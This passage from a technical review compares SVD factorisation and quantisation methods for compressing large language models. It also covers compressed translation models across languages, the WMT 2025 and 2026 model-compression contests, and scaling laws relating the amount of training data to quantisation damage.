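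The damage then passes from layer to layer. At the same ratio, *AA-SVD* compared the outputs inside the truncated LLaMA-7B with those inside the original. The two sets were nearly perpendicular from the first few layers on, so the later layers received inputs unrelated to those they were trained on.

### Weighting the error before truncation

Hsu and colleagues tested FWSVD on BERT. The method weights the approximation error by Fisher information, which is the average squared slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It sums these values along each row of the weight matrix, multiplies the row by the square root of the sum, truncates the matrix to a lower rank, and then undoes the multiplication. A separate factor for every weight would be more precise, but the best low-rank matrix would then have no simple formula.

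BERT recovered from FWSVD compression with further training, but without that training FWSVD loses too much quality on large models. On Llama 2-7B at a compression ratio of 1.67, Hu and colleagues report a perplexity of 8,060 for FWSVD and 39,661 for plain truncation. ASVD, which instead scales the matrix by the typical size of each input activation, gives 1,609.

SVD-LLM accounts for correlations between inputs, which ASVD ignores, by truncating WΣ^½ instead of W. This is called whitening. Suppose a layer has the weight rows (2, −2) and (1, 1), and its two inputs again each have a mean square of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Because the inputs usually move together, their difference is small and their sum is large.

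| Row of W | Squared size of the weights | Mean square of the output |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 8 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3.8 |

Truncating W to rank 1 keeps the first row, which has 80% of the squared size of the weights but produces only 17% of the squared output. ASVD also keeps the first row, because both inputs have the same typical size and its scaling changes nothing. Whitening truncates WΣ^½ instead. Σ^½ has entries of about 0.85 on the diagonal and 0.53 elsewhere, so the rows of WΣ^½ are (0.63, −0.63) and (1.38, 1.38). Their squared sizes are 0.8 and 3.8, which match the squared sizes of the outputs. Truncation therefore keeps the second row, which multiplication by Σ^−½ turns back into (1, 1), and 83% of the squared output is preserved.

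Whitening keeps compression from making Llama 2-7B useless, but the model is still damaged. *AA-SVD* reports a perplexity of 8.41 for SVD-LLM at a compression ratio of 1.25 and 16.47 at 1.67. Kalle and colleagues obtained 8.5 and 17.3 with their own version of whitening. Hu and colleagues list 161 for SVD-LLM at 1.67, which is probably an error, because they also list 272 at 2 and 90 at 2.5, which would mean that perplexity falls as compression increases.

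### Errors that travel through the network

Whitening minimises each layer's error on the inputs it would receive in the original model. After compression, each layer receives slightly different inputs because earlier layers have changed. Hu and colleagues compared Llama 2-7B's layer outputs before and after SVD-LLM, using a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction. The similarity fell steadily with depth, from 0.97 to 0.79.

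SAES-SVD compresses the layers in order and gives each one two targets. A layer's outputs should be close to those the original matrix would produce from the same inputs, which now come from compressed layers, and also close to that layer's outputs in the uncompressed model. For each layer, SAES-SVD chooses the balance between the two targets for which the singular values it keeps make up the largest share of the total of the squared singular values. At a ratio of 1.25, adding the second target reduced the perplexity of Llama 2-7B from 9.34 to 7.66, and the adaptive balance reduced it further to 7.37.

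*AA-SVD* also trains the factors. After truncating all the matrices in a block, the network's repeating unit, it adjusts them together so that the block's output matches the original's. This training uses only 256 samples of text, yet it affects quality more than the choice of truncation method does. On LLaMA-7B at a ratio of 1.25, it reduced perplexity from 7.89 to 6.89 after truncation with whitening, and from about 20,000 to 7.35 after plain truncation. Factors of the same size can therefore produce a reasonable model even when plain truncation alone does not.

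The paper also tested truncation that maps the altered inputs to the original outputs. Without block training, this did slightly better than ordinary whitening (7.68 against 7.89), but with block training it did slightly worse, so the final method uses ordinary whitening.

Complete-SVD instead accounts for how an error in a layer's output affects the logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities for the next token. Before truncation, it multiplies the matrix by Σ^½ on the input side and by G^½ on the output side, where G measures how strongly each direction of the layer's output moves the logits. Computing G exactly for Llama 2-7B would take about 66 million backward passes (gradient computations) for each calibration sequence, so Kalle and colleagues estimate it from 64 passes with random combinations of logits.

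At a ratio of 1.25, the output weighting alone gave a perplexity of 21.8, the input weighting alone 8.5 and the two together 7.5. Weighting by the inputs evidently helps more than weighting by the effect on the output, which fits the weak results of FWSVD. Complete-SVD counts changes in all logits equally. Its perplexity on text from outside the calibration set was up to 28% lower than that of a variant that gives more weight to probable tokens, but its task accuracy was 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points lower.

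### How many singular values each matrix keeps

The methods above usually shrink every layer by the same proportion. Dobi-SVD learns a separate cut-off k for each matrix. It multiplies the i-th singular value by ½ + ½·tanh(10(k − i)), which is close to 1 for i below k and close to 0 for i above it. This factor changes smoothly around k, so an optimiser can adjust k to reduce the model's loss while a penalty keeps the total size near the target. LLaMA-7B has only 224 cut-offs, and training them takes about eight hours on one graphics processor. Earlier layers tend to keep more singular values than later ones.

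Dobi-SVD also stores its factors differently. For a square matrix, it stores both factors in 8 bits instead of 16 and can therefore keep twice as many singular values in the same space. Results on LLaMA-7B separate the two ideas:

| LLaMA-7B, WikiText-2 perplexity | Stated ratio 1.25 | Stated ratio 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cut-offs, 16-bit factors | 8.87 | 58.0 |
| Learned cut-offs, 16-bit factors | 8.54 | 46.2 |
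| Learned cut-offs, 8-bit storage | 6.08 | 9.95 |

Most of the improvement comes from quantisation. At the higher ratio, the learned cut-offs raised perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, from 145 to 191, so they seem to have fitted the WikiText-2 training samples too closely.

Other ways of dividing up the ranks have worked better. Kalle and colleagues used LEMS, which reduces one layer at a time to a tenth of its size, measures how much the model's predictions change, and assigns ranks accordingly. For Llama 3-8B with 90% of the parameters kept, a compression ratio of 1.11, this lowered Complete-SVD's perplexity on C4 from 22.4 to 11.4, compared with 9.5 for the uncompressed model. With LEMS, the choice among recent truncation methods hardly mattered at this ratio, but it did matter with 70% kept. Hu and colleagues likewise lowered perplexity on LLaMA-7B from 10.42 to 7.48 at a ratio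 of 1.67 by giving SAES-SVD the unequal ranks from ASVD.

### Llama 2-7B under each method

The next table collects WikiText-2 perplexities for Llama 2-7B, which has 5.47 before compression, at three compression ratios.

| Method | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truncation | 19,438 | 44,495 | 65,187 |
| FWSVD | – | 8,060 | 27,213 |
| ASVD | – | 1,609 | 10,004 |
| SVD-LLM | 8.41 | 16.47 | – |
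| Complete-SVD | 7.5 | 13.3 | – |
| SAES-SVD | 7.37 | 11.35 | 23.89 |
| AA-SVD | 6.84 | 8.55 | – |
| Dobi-SVD, 8-bit storage | 5.92 | 7.88 | 9.47 |
| Complete-SVD, 8-bit storage | 5.8 | 7.0 | – |

The figures come from several papers, so small differences mean little. The 9.47 for Dobi-SVD probably belongs to a lower compression ratio, because Wang and colleagues report that the model shrank from 12.6 GB to 6.8 GB, a ratio of only about 1.9.

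Even the best 16-bit low-rank factors do a lot of damage for the space they save. Shrinking the layers by a fifth with AA-SVD raises the loss by 0.22, while shrinking them by almost three-quarters with 4-bit GPTQ raises it by 0.07 or less.

WikiText-2 results also understate the damage these methods do, because the methods normally use its training portion for calibration. On Llama 3-8B at a ratio of 1.11, SVD-LLM raised perplexity from 6.1 to 10.1 on WikiText-2, but from 9.5 to 39.6 on C4. When Kalle and colleagues calibrated Complete-SVD on C4 instead of WikiText-2, the perplexity of Llama 2-7B at a ratio of 1.25 fell from 15.2 to 11.6 on C4 and rose from 7.5 to 9.9 on WikiText-2. A method's rank in the table may therefore partly reflect how closely it fits the calibration text.

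A model can also lose knowledge while its perplexity stays low. The compressed Llama 2-7B model with a perplexity of 9.47 scored 24.1% on MMLU, compared with 41.0% for the original. MMLU is a set of exam questions with four options each, so 24.1% is no better than guessing. A model compressed with Dobi-SVD at a stated ratio of 1.25 still scored 38.6%.

### Factorising and quantising together

Because factors are ordinary matrices, a quantiser can round them like any others. Kalle and colleagues applied 3-bit GPTQ to the factors that Complete-SVD had produced from Llama 2-7B:

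| Numbers kept | Perplexity before GPTQ | Perplexity after GPTQ | Size before | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5 | 9.2 | 10.1 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 60% | 13.3 | 16.7 | 7.7 GB | 1.9 GB |

The overall compression ratios are about 5 and 7. GPTQ added 0.20 and 0.23 to the loss, less than the 0.35 to 0.62 it added to the unfactorised models at 3 bits. Wang and colleagues found that the entries of such factors follow narrow bell-shaped distributions, which makes them easy to round.

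It is harder to tell whether factorising before quantising is better than simply using fewer bits. Wang and colleagues applied 4-bit GPTQ to a Dobi-SVD model with a stated ratio of 1.25 and got a perplexity of 7.01, better than the 8.07 of 3-bit GPTQ alone. One of their tables lists both models at 2.8 GB, but another lists the combined model at 3.1 GB. Hu and colleagues compared SAES-SVD plus GPTQ with 3-bit GPTQ alone at what they call an equal 3 bits. The combination had a perplexity of 7.64 rather than 10.17 on Llama 2-7B, and 9.87 rather than 12.29 on Qwen2.5-7B. They do not state which rank and bit width they combined, so readers cannot check that the sizes match. An advantage for the combination is plausible, because quantisation damage grows steeply below 4 bits and a modest truncation might do less harm than removing another bit, but confirming it needs a comparison at equal bytes.

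Kang and Ryu's method splits each matrix into its singular components and learns how many bits, from 0 to 5, to give each one. A component given 0 bits is dropped, so the method truncates and quantises in one step. To keep the size fixed, it divides a set number of bits among the components in proportion to learned scores, rounds each share down, and gives the leftover bits to the components that lost most in the rounding. It also trains the components block by block to reproduce the original outputs.

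Llama 2-7B scored 49.1% on the eight tests when compressed to an average of 1.61 bits per weight, compared with 40.9% when OmniQuant compressed it to 2 bits. The higher score was still 14 points below that of the uncompressed model. The advantage over OmniQuant may come as much from the training as from the mix of rank and bits.

### The same compressor on different models

Some of these papers apply one compressor to several models, and the models differ considerably in how much quality they lose. The first column of results in the next table shows how much of its accuracy above guessing each model keeps after 2-bit GPTQ in Kang and Ryu's tests. The other two show the rise in loss on WikiText-2 at a ratio of 1.25, calculated from perplexities in *AA-SVD*.

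| Model | Accuracy above guessing kept at 2 bits | Rise in loss, SVD-LLM | Rise in loss, AA-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 22% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2-7B | 11% | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3-8B | 2% | 0.82 | 0.43 |

The three models rank in the same order by quality lost under quantisation and factorisation, although the two methods introduce very different errors. Model size explains some of this ranking. Llama 2-13B loses less than Llama 2-7B, and the original LLaMA with 30 billion weights keeps 47% of its above-chance accuracy when quantised to 2 bits. But Llama 3-8B, which is slightly larger than Llama 2-7B, loses about twice as much to factorisation, even with the better method.

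Benchmarks of finished models can rank compression methods, but they cannot show which part of a model's training made it fragile under compression, because they take each model's training as given. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 on far more text than Llama 2, enlarged the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens to 128,000, and changed other parts of the recipe at the same time. Separating the effects of these changes requires experiments that vary the training and keep the compression method fixed, as Dolatabadi and colleagues did with NuMuon.

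## Tests of compressed translation models

Almost all the benchmarks in the previous section are in English, the most common language in the training data of most general language models. Translation tests show whether a model loses as much in other languages. Most of the recent tests use a general language model that can translate, compressed with PTQ.

### Five models in six languages

Marie and Fujita quantised the weights of three Qwen3 models (1.7, 8 and 32 billion weights), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Each model translated WMT24++, a set of literary, news, social-media and speech texts, between English and 55 other languages. They report COMET scores for six of these languages: Japanese, French, Polish, Bengali, Malayalam and Zulu.

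They used four quantisers. AWQ and the NF4 format in bitsandbytes ran at 4 bits only, while GGUF and AutoRound ran at both 4 and 2 bits. GGUF is the file format of the llama.cpp software, which estimates from calibration text how much each weight matters and rounds the important ones more accurately. AutoRound takes 512 optimisation steps on calibration text to decide whether to round each weight up or down.

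At 4 bits the two largest models rarely lost more than one COMET point, and the smallest lost up to 5.4. Llama-3.1-8B lost at most 3.3 points when it translated from English. Its losses in the other direction were much less even:

| Llama-3.1-8B into English, 4 bits | Japanese | French | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET before compression | 79.3 | 81.6 | 79.1 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 58.4 |
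| Change with AWQ | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −4.0 | −9.3 | −1.4 |
| Change with bitsandbytes | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −7.7 | −9.7 | −2.1 |
| Change with GGUF | −0.8 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −4.2 | −3.0 | −0.6 |
| Change with AutoRound | −1.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −11.2 | −4.7 | −1.4 |

Qwen3-8B lost less than one point on Bengali and Malayalam in the same test. Its developers list both languages as supported, whereas Llama 3.1 officially supports neither.

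The Bengali losses may reflect frequent failures to produce any English translation, rather than a gradual decline in accuracy. With GGUF, Llama-3.1-8B had a COMET score of 68.0 on Bengali to English at 4 bits but 70.2 at 2 bits, although 2-bit rounding does far more damage to the weights. In a separate run, Marie and Fujita also computed chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference. The original model scored 32.6, the 4-bit version 18.7 and the 2-bit version 34.3. The paper reports that quantisation sometimes removed a model's ability to translate into English. If that happened here, COMET's leniency towards untranslated text would explain why it fell so much less than chrF.

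A model trained specifically for translation can also lose quality at 4 bits. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes one with 1.8 billion weights. The model scored 0.8361 on a variant of COMET when translating between Chinese and other languages before compression, and 0.8379 in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Its accuracy fell noticeably with 4-bit GPTQ.

### Do weaker languages lose more?

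Marie and Fujita conclude that the lower a language's score before quantisation, the more its translation quality drops. To check this, the table gives the change in COMET in their 2-bit GGUF results for translation from English, with the original score in brackets.

| Model | Japanese | French | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −11.0 (80.4) | −8.0 (74.2) | −16.5 (64.7) | −19.3 (50.1) | −12.2 (35.9) | +3.9 (27.3) |
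| Qwen3-8B | −2.0 (85.7) | −1.6 (80.8) | −6.1 (78.6) | −16.2 (76.1) | −17.3 (57.9) | −4.3 (42.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8.9 (81.6) | −4.3 (77.7) | −11.2 (78.0) | −29.4 (75.6) | −18.6 (57.9) | −10.0 (45.5) |
| Qwen3-32B | −1.1 (87.1) | −1.2 (81.7) | −3.7 (81.8) | −5.3 (80.0) | −9.3 (65.4) | −10.9 (54.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.4 (85.6) | −1.2 (81.0) | −1.9 (82.9) | −2.0 (80.9) | −4.4 (67.6) | −8.8 (67.5) |

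The claim fits the two largest models fairly well, but not the three smaller ones. Zulu has the lowest starting score in every row, yet in the smaller models it loses much less than Bengali, and in Qwen3-1.7B it gains. Zulu output that starts at 27 or 42 is probably already so poor that compression can't make it much worse. The claim also fails for Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits, where Zulu into English starts lowest and loses at most 2.1 points.

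Even when a model translates well before compression, its original score is a weak guide to how much it will lose. Llama-3.1-8B scores nearly as high in Bengali as in French before compression, but loses 29.4 points in Bengali and 4.3 in French. Since COMET scores are not comparable across languages, it is safer to compare models within one language. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are about the same size, start within a point of each other in Bengali and go through the same quantiser, yet Llama loses 13 points more. Llama also loses more than Qwen in French, which Llama officially supports, so a lack of Bengali training data cannot fully explain the gap. Something else about the two models, which differ in both architecture and training, makes Llama more fragile.

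Compression seems to damage a model's ability to write a language more than its ability to read it. At 2 bits, Qwen3-8B lost 16.2 points when translating from English to Bengali but only 2.3 from Bengali to English, and for Malayalam the losses were 17.3 and 2.7. Part of this difference may come from the test set, whose texts were originally written in English. Their translations tend to be simpler and more regular, which makes them easier to translate back.

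The choice of quantiser matters even more at 2 bits. From English to Japanese, AutoRound lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 85.7 to 47.0, while GGUF lowered it only to 83.7. But Marie and Fujita do not report file sizes, and GGUF's 2-bit format stores some matrices at higher precision, so some of its advantage may come from larger files. Results at 4 bits also depend on the model. The bitsandbytes quantiser was competitive on the 8-billion-weight models but the worst of the four on Llama-3.3-70B, where it lowered the Zulu-to-English score by 6.2 points and the other three lowered it by at most 0.6.

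### Calibration in the target language

GGUF quantisation calibrated on English text might poorly preserve weights that the model needs for Bengali. Marie and Fujita tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, calibrating with 10,000 tokens of web text in either English or Bengali.

| COMET | English to Bengali | Bengali to English | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 75.6 | 72.4 | 77.7 |
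| 4 bits, English calibration | 75.1 | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| 4 bits, Bengali calibration | 75.1 | 65.8 | 77.3 |
| 2 bits, English calibration | 44.9 | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| 2 bits, Bengali calibration | 48.0 | 71.5 | 73.5 |

Bengali calibration recovers 3.1 of the 30.7 points that English-to-Bengali translation loses at 2 bits. For Bengali-to-English translation, the paper's text and table give different results. In the text, Bengali calibration gains 0.8 points at 2 bits and changes almost nothing at 4 bits, but in the table it loses 0.8 points at 2 bits and gains 1.9 at 4 bits.

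Even the gain of 3.1 points may be partly chance. In the main experiment, which used English Wikipedia text for calibration, the same 2-bit model scored 46.2 from English to Bengali, 1.3 points more than with English web text. From Bengali to English at 4 bits, the scores with the two English calibration texts differed by 4.1 points. All the scores come from single runs, so the experiment supports at most a small benefit from matching the language, and only at 2 bits.

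### The 2025 compression contest

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has run a model compression contest since 2025. The organisers run every entry on the same hardware so that speed and size can be compared. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gaido, Gowda et al., 2025) describes the first edition. The constrained track required teams to compress Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, for Czech to German, Japanese to Chinese or English to Arabic translation. A second track allowed any model but attracted no entries.

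The organisers measured file size, tokens translated per second on an A100 processor, and translation quality on two automatic metrics, XCOMET and MetricX, which compare a translation with a reference. XCOMET is related to COMET. MetricX estimates errors, so a lower score is better. The results below are for Czech to German, and the bitsandbytes entries are the organisers' own baselines.

| Entry | Method | Size (GB) | Compression ratio | XCOMET | MetricX |
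|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 15.0 | 1 | 55.3 | 5.08 |
| bitsandbytes | 8 bits | 8.5 | 1.8 | 55.6 | 5.08 |
| bitsandbytes | 4-bit NF4, quantised scales | 5.3 | 2.8 | 55.5 | 5.15 |
| LeanAya | Quantisation with a learned grid | 7.2 | 2.1 | 53.2 | 5.36 |
| AyaQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 7.6 | 2.0 | 40.3 | 8.70 |
| TCD-Kreasof | 24 of 32 layers kept | 12.0 | 1.3 | 39.9 | 7.93 |
| TCD-Kreasof | 16 of 32 layers kept | 8.5 | 1.8 | 21.4 | 14.53 |
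| Vicomtech | A quarter of layers merged away, 4 bits | 4.5 | 3.3 | 41.2 | 7.52 |
| Vicomtech | Three-quarters merged away, 4 bits | 2.9 | 5.2 | 31.1 | 11.04 |

The organisers' 4-bit baseline, which needs no calibration data, beat every team on quality and all but Vicomtech on size. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered the score by 15 points, even after further training on 100,000 sentences. AyaQ's loss is harder to explain, because 4-bit GPTQ usually does little harm. The team submitted no description of its system, and a fault in its setup seems more likely than a weakness of GPTQ.

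Vicomtech's entries also suggest that rounding harms a model more when it has fewer layers. The original model scored as well in 4-bit NF4 as in 8 bits. After Vicomtech removed a quarter of the layers by merging and retrained the model, going from 8 bits to 4 lowered the score by 3.2 points. The drop was 2.7 points with half the layers removed, but there was no drop with three-quarters removed, perhaps because the smallest model's translations were already so poor.

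Smaller files did not always make translation faster. When translating one sentence at a time, the original model produced 33 tokens per second and the smallest bitsandbytes version produced 20. Some compressed models also produced text unrelated to the source. Gaido and colleagues counted an output as a possible hallucination if it was at least twice as long as the source sentence. The original model produced 83 of these among 2,868 segments, and the 16-layer version produced 335.

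### The 2026 contest

Thirteen teams took part in the second edition. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Czech to German, English to Chinese and English to Egyptian Arabic. In the constrained track, teams could use any compression technique, but the final model had to be derived from Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that also accepts images (WMT, 2026). In the unconstrained track, teams could start from any model with fewer than 20 billion weights.

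The organisers ran all the entries on one H100 processor. They measured quality with COMET-Kiwi and a version of MetricX, which both score a translation from the source sentence alone, because the references they had planned to use were not yet public. They had also planned to measure memory use on the processor, but the figures were not comparable between systems. The table shows selected constrained entries for Czech to German, with speed in characters per second averaged over the languages each entry supported.

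| Entry | Method | Size (GiB) | Compression ratio | COMET-Kiwi | MetricX | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 22.7 | 1 | 56.3 | 6.31 | 735 |
| TahomaMT | FP8 weights and activations | 10.7 | 2.1 | 56.2 | 6.42 | 5,591 |
| Tiny Titans | 4-bit GPTQ | 7.1 | 3.2 | 56.3 | 6.36 | 937 |
| arc/ilsp | 4-bit GPTQ, smaller vocabulary | 6.6 | 3.4 | 56.1 | 6.42 | 3,543 |
| TahomaMT | 4-bit weights, FP8 activations | 6.0 | 3.8 | 54.9 | 6.52 | 4,890 |
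| Vicomtech | 25% of feed-forward units removed, 4 bits | 5.7 | 4.0 | 53.7 | 10.37 | 5,015 |
| Vicomtech | 50% removed, retrained, 4 bits | 4.3 | 5.3 | 44.3 | 14.38 | 5,475 |
| Tiny Titans | SVD, retrained | 11.8 | 1.9 | 31.5 | 19.78 | 17 |
| Tiny Titans | SVD, retrained, 4 bits | 5.0 | 4.6 | 24.3 | 21.68 | 877 |
| TMU-onono | Diagonal and binary factors, retrained | 2.3 | 9.8 | 27.9 | 18.85 | 445 |

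Quantisation alone reduced the model to about a third of its size. Several teams shrank it further by removing the component that processes images, which the task did not need, and some also removed vocabulary entries for unused scripts. TahomaMT cut the vocabulary from 262,208 entries to 192,347. These deletions did no measurable harm on the three language pairs, but the resulting model is no longer general-purpose.

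Quantising to 4 bits seems to cause a small loss in quality, although Gowda and colleagues conclude that 4-bit and 8-bit systems stay within the noise of the metrics. From Czech to German, all the entries that quantised every layer to 4 bits without removing layers or feed-forward units had a higher MetricX error than the original, by 0.05 to 0.21. In *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank*, Gowda (2026) also finds a small 4-bit loss in TahomaMT, his own entry to the contest he co-organised.

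Removing parts of the network reduced translation quality much more. The Pare4Bit team submitted a 4-bit model with a MetricX error of 6.46 and a second version without four of the 48 layers. The second version was only 0.4 GiB smaller, and its error was 7.41 even after retraining. Vicomtech removed half of the units in the middle of the feed-forward blocks, which reduced the COMET-Kiwi score to 26.5. Retraining raised it to 44.3, still 12 points below the original model's score.

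None of the constrained entries quantised below 4 bits. The contest therefore shows that structural methods failed at compression ratios above 4, but not that quantisation would have done better at the same size. Marie and Fujita's 2-bit results suggest that quantisation might do better for well-supported languages. For Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than Gemma 3 12B, 2-bit GGUF lowered scores by only about two points in Japanese and French.

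Choosing the original model mattered more than choosing among good 4-bit quantisers. Pare4Bit's unconstrained entry was a 4-bit version of the newer Gemma 4 12B that Google had trained with quantisation. Its MetricX error from English to Egyptian Arabic was 4.49, compared with 5.36 for the uncompressed Gemma 3. The Latvian company Tilde entered a translation model with 8 billion weights, which it had trained to imitate a larger one. A 4-bit floating-point format reduced this model from 15.2 to 5.3 GiB and its COMET-Kiwi score from 58.1 to 58.0. Some models contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Removing experts was less successful. *ESTS at WMT26* (2026) describes versions of gpt-oss-20b with different numbers of experts removed. In the organisers' tests from English to Chinese, the 5.2 GiB version had a COMET-Kiwi score of 72.4 and the 4.6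 GiB version had 68.9.

Speed depended on the software at least as much as on the bit width. TahomaMT's FP8 entry ran more than seven times as fast as the original, but the organisers' 8-bit bitsandbytes baseline ran at about half the original's speed.

### Factorised translation models

Factorisation was used in translation before these contests. Earlier neural models built only for translation had a large part of their weights in the embedding table, which stores one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. Factorising a table with 32,000 entries of 512 numbers each at rank 128 makes it 3.9 times smaller. GroupReduce, a method from 2018, divided the vocabulary by word frequency and gave frequent words a higher rank than rare ones. The saving matters less in today's larger models. In Gemma 3 12B, the embedding table is only 9% of the text model according to Gowda, and the WMT teams shrank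 it by deleting entries or storing its numbers in 8 bits each.

The two SVD entries from Tiny Titans are the clearest recent test of low-rank factorisation on translation. The team factorised selected matrices with a method that takes the activations into account, then trained the result to reproduce the original model's probabilities. The factorised model was larger than the team's 4-bit GPTQ entry, at 11.8 GiB against 7.1, but scored 25 points lower on COMET-Kiwi, even though both entries started from the same model and translated the same texts. It is unclear whether better truncation or longer retraining would have prevented this drop. The factorised model also slowed from 352 characters per second when translating one sentence at a time to 33 when translating 64 at once, which may point to an implementation problem.

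TMU-onono used a different factorisation, *DiBA* (2026), which replaces a matrix with the product D₁B₁D₂B₂D₃, where the D matrices are diagonal and the B matrices contain only zeros and ones. The binary matrices need one bit per entry, and multiplying by them requires only additions. After factorisation, the method retrains the diagonal entries and leaves the binary ones fixed. Retraining raised accuracy from 77% to 98% on a small speech-recognition task. On Gemma 3 12B, the method left translation quality at about half the original score, but its compression ratio was 9.8, or about 1.6 bits per original weight, and no other entry was nearly as small.

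Papers on factorisation methods seldom test translation. *SVD-LLM V2* (2025) uses ten datasets: two for perplexity, six for classification and two for written answers to questions. None involves translation. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) reports that LLaMA-7B with 90% of its parameters kept averages 58.2% accuracy on six English multiple-choice tasks, compared with 58.5% for the original. Such mild truncation might also preserve translation quality, or it might remove directions that matter mainly for languages rare in the training and calibration text. Testing this would require translation scores at several ranks, for both well-supported and poorly supported languages. The WMT entries do not provide these, as they cover only one language pair and use severe compression.

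## Scaling laws and public training runs on data volume and learning-rate decay

The same compression methods harm Llama 3-8B more than Llama 2-7B, and Meta trained Llama 3 on far more text. Two papers from November 2024 argued that, in general, a model of a given size loses more quality under PTQ when it is trained on more tokens. Both fitted formulas to their measurements, and one used its formula to forecast that quantisation to 2 or 3 bits would severely damage future models. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues replied, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, that these formulas mostly reflect how the learning rate changes during training.

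### Two fitted laws

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then quantised them with GPTQ. The damage grew with the number of tokens at every model size. For a fixed number of tokens it was smaller in larger models, and it rose exponentially as they removed bits. Their formula is

δ = C · (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) · e^(−P/c)

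Here δ is the rise in loss from quantisation, D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights outside the embedding table, and P is the number of bits per weight after quantisation. C, a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the runs, with a = 0.51, b = 0.34 and c = 0.59. Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants depend on the architecture and the data, so ratios are safer to use than absolute values. If quantising a model to 4 bits raises its loss by 0.02, training it on ten times as many tokens would multiply that rise by 10^0.51, or 3.2, to 0.064. Going from 4 bits to 3 would multiply it by a further e^(1/0.59), or 5.4, to 0.35.

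More data also lowers the uncompressed loss, so the quantised model improves only while this gain exceeds the extra damage from quantisation. In the fitted law, the data-dependent part of the uncompressed loss falls roughly as 1/√D, while the damage grows roughly as √D. The next table illustrates this with invented coefficients, where x is the amount of data in arbitrary units.

| Data x | Data part of the loss, 0.4/√x | Damage, 0.1√x | Sum |
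|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Beyond x = 4, further training makes the quantised model worse while the uncompressed one keeps improving. Kumar and colleagues observed this reversal at their highest ratios of tokens to weights. Under their constants, each additional bit multiplies the amount of data at the turning point by about 5.4, so at 8 bits the turning point is far out of reach. For models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per weight, however, they expect the effect to become noticeable at around 5 bits.

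Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied larger models by using Pythia, a public suite whose developers released checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). They took 20 checkpoints from each of six models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights and up to 206 billion tokens of training, and quantised them with GPTQ to 2, 3 and 4 bits. With the same meanings for D, N and P, their fitted law for the rise in loss is

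Δ = 0.017 · D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 · P^5.4967)

For a model with 7 billion weights, 100 trillion training tokens and 4-bit storage, D^0.5251 is about 22.5 million, N^0.2261 is about 168 and P^5.4967 is about 2,040. The predicted rise in loss is 0.017 × 22,500,000 / (168 × 2,040), or about 1.1, which would triple the perplexity. The next table gives the formula's predictions at 4 bits for other model sizes and amounts of data.

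| Weights | 1 trillion tokens | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| 70 billion | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 405 billion | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

Ouyang and colleagues expected developers to reach 100 trillion training tokens in 2025 or 2026, and concluded that low-bit quantisation might work poorly for such models. They also proposed using the law to judge whether a model has had enough training, based on how much quantisation raises its loss. They estimated that a model with 405 billion weights would need nearly 50 trillion tokens before 4-bit quantisation raised its loss by 0.2, so they suggested that developers were still undertraining the largest models.

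The two laws agree fairly well on the effect of data, although the models, datasets and formulas differ:

| Change | Effect on damage, Kumar | Effect on damage, Ouyang | Growth of squared rounding step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the tokens | × 3.2 | × 3.4 | – |
| Ten times the weights | ÷ 2.2 | ÷ 1.7 | – |
| 4 bits to 3 | × 5.4 | × 4.9 | × 5.4 |
| 3 bits to 2 | × 5.4 | × 9.3 | × 9 |

Both groups found the same trend with AWQ and with simple rounding, so it is not specific to GPTQ. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) similarly reports that changes to the weights in general harm a model more the longer it was pretrained. It leaves the role of the optimiser and other training settings to later work.

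The forecasts deserve less confidence than the fits, because the figure for 100 trillion tokens extends the Pythia law to almost 500 times as many tokens as any checkpoint used to fit it. Even at 2 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 2-7B, the law predicts damage of 0.14 at 4 bits and 0.69 at 3 bits. The GPTQ results for 7-billion-weight Llama models were lower, at most 0.07 at 4 bits and between 0.35 and 0.62 at 3 bits. Small models have nevertheless moved much closer to the forecast range. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026). That is about 60,000 tokens per weight, compared with fewer than 1,000 in Kumar's runs.

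### Tokens and learning rate changed together

Pythia's developers used a cosine schedule. After a short warm-up, the learning rate η at step t of a run with T steps is

η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

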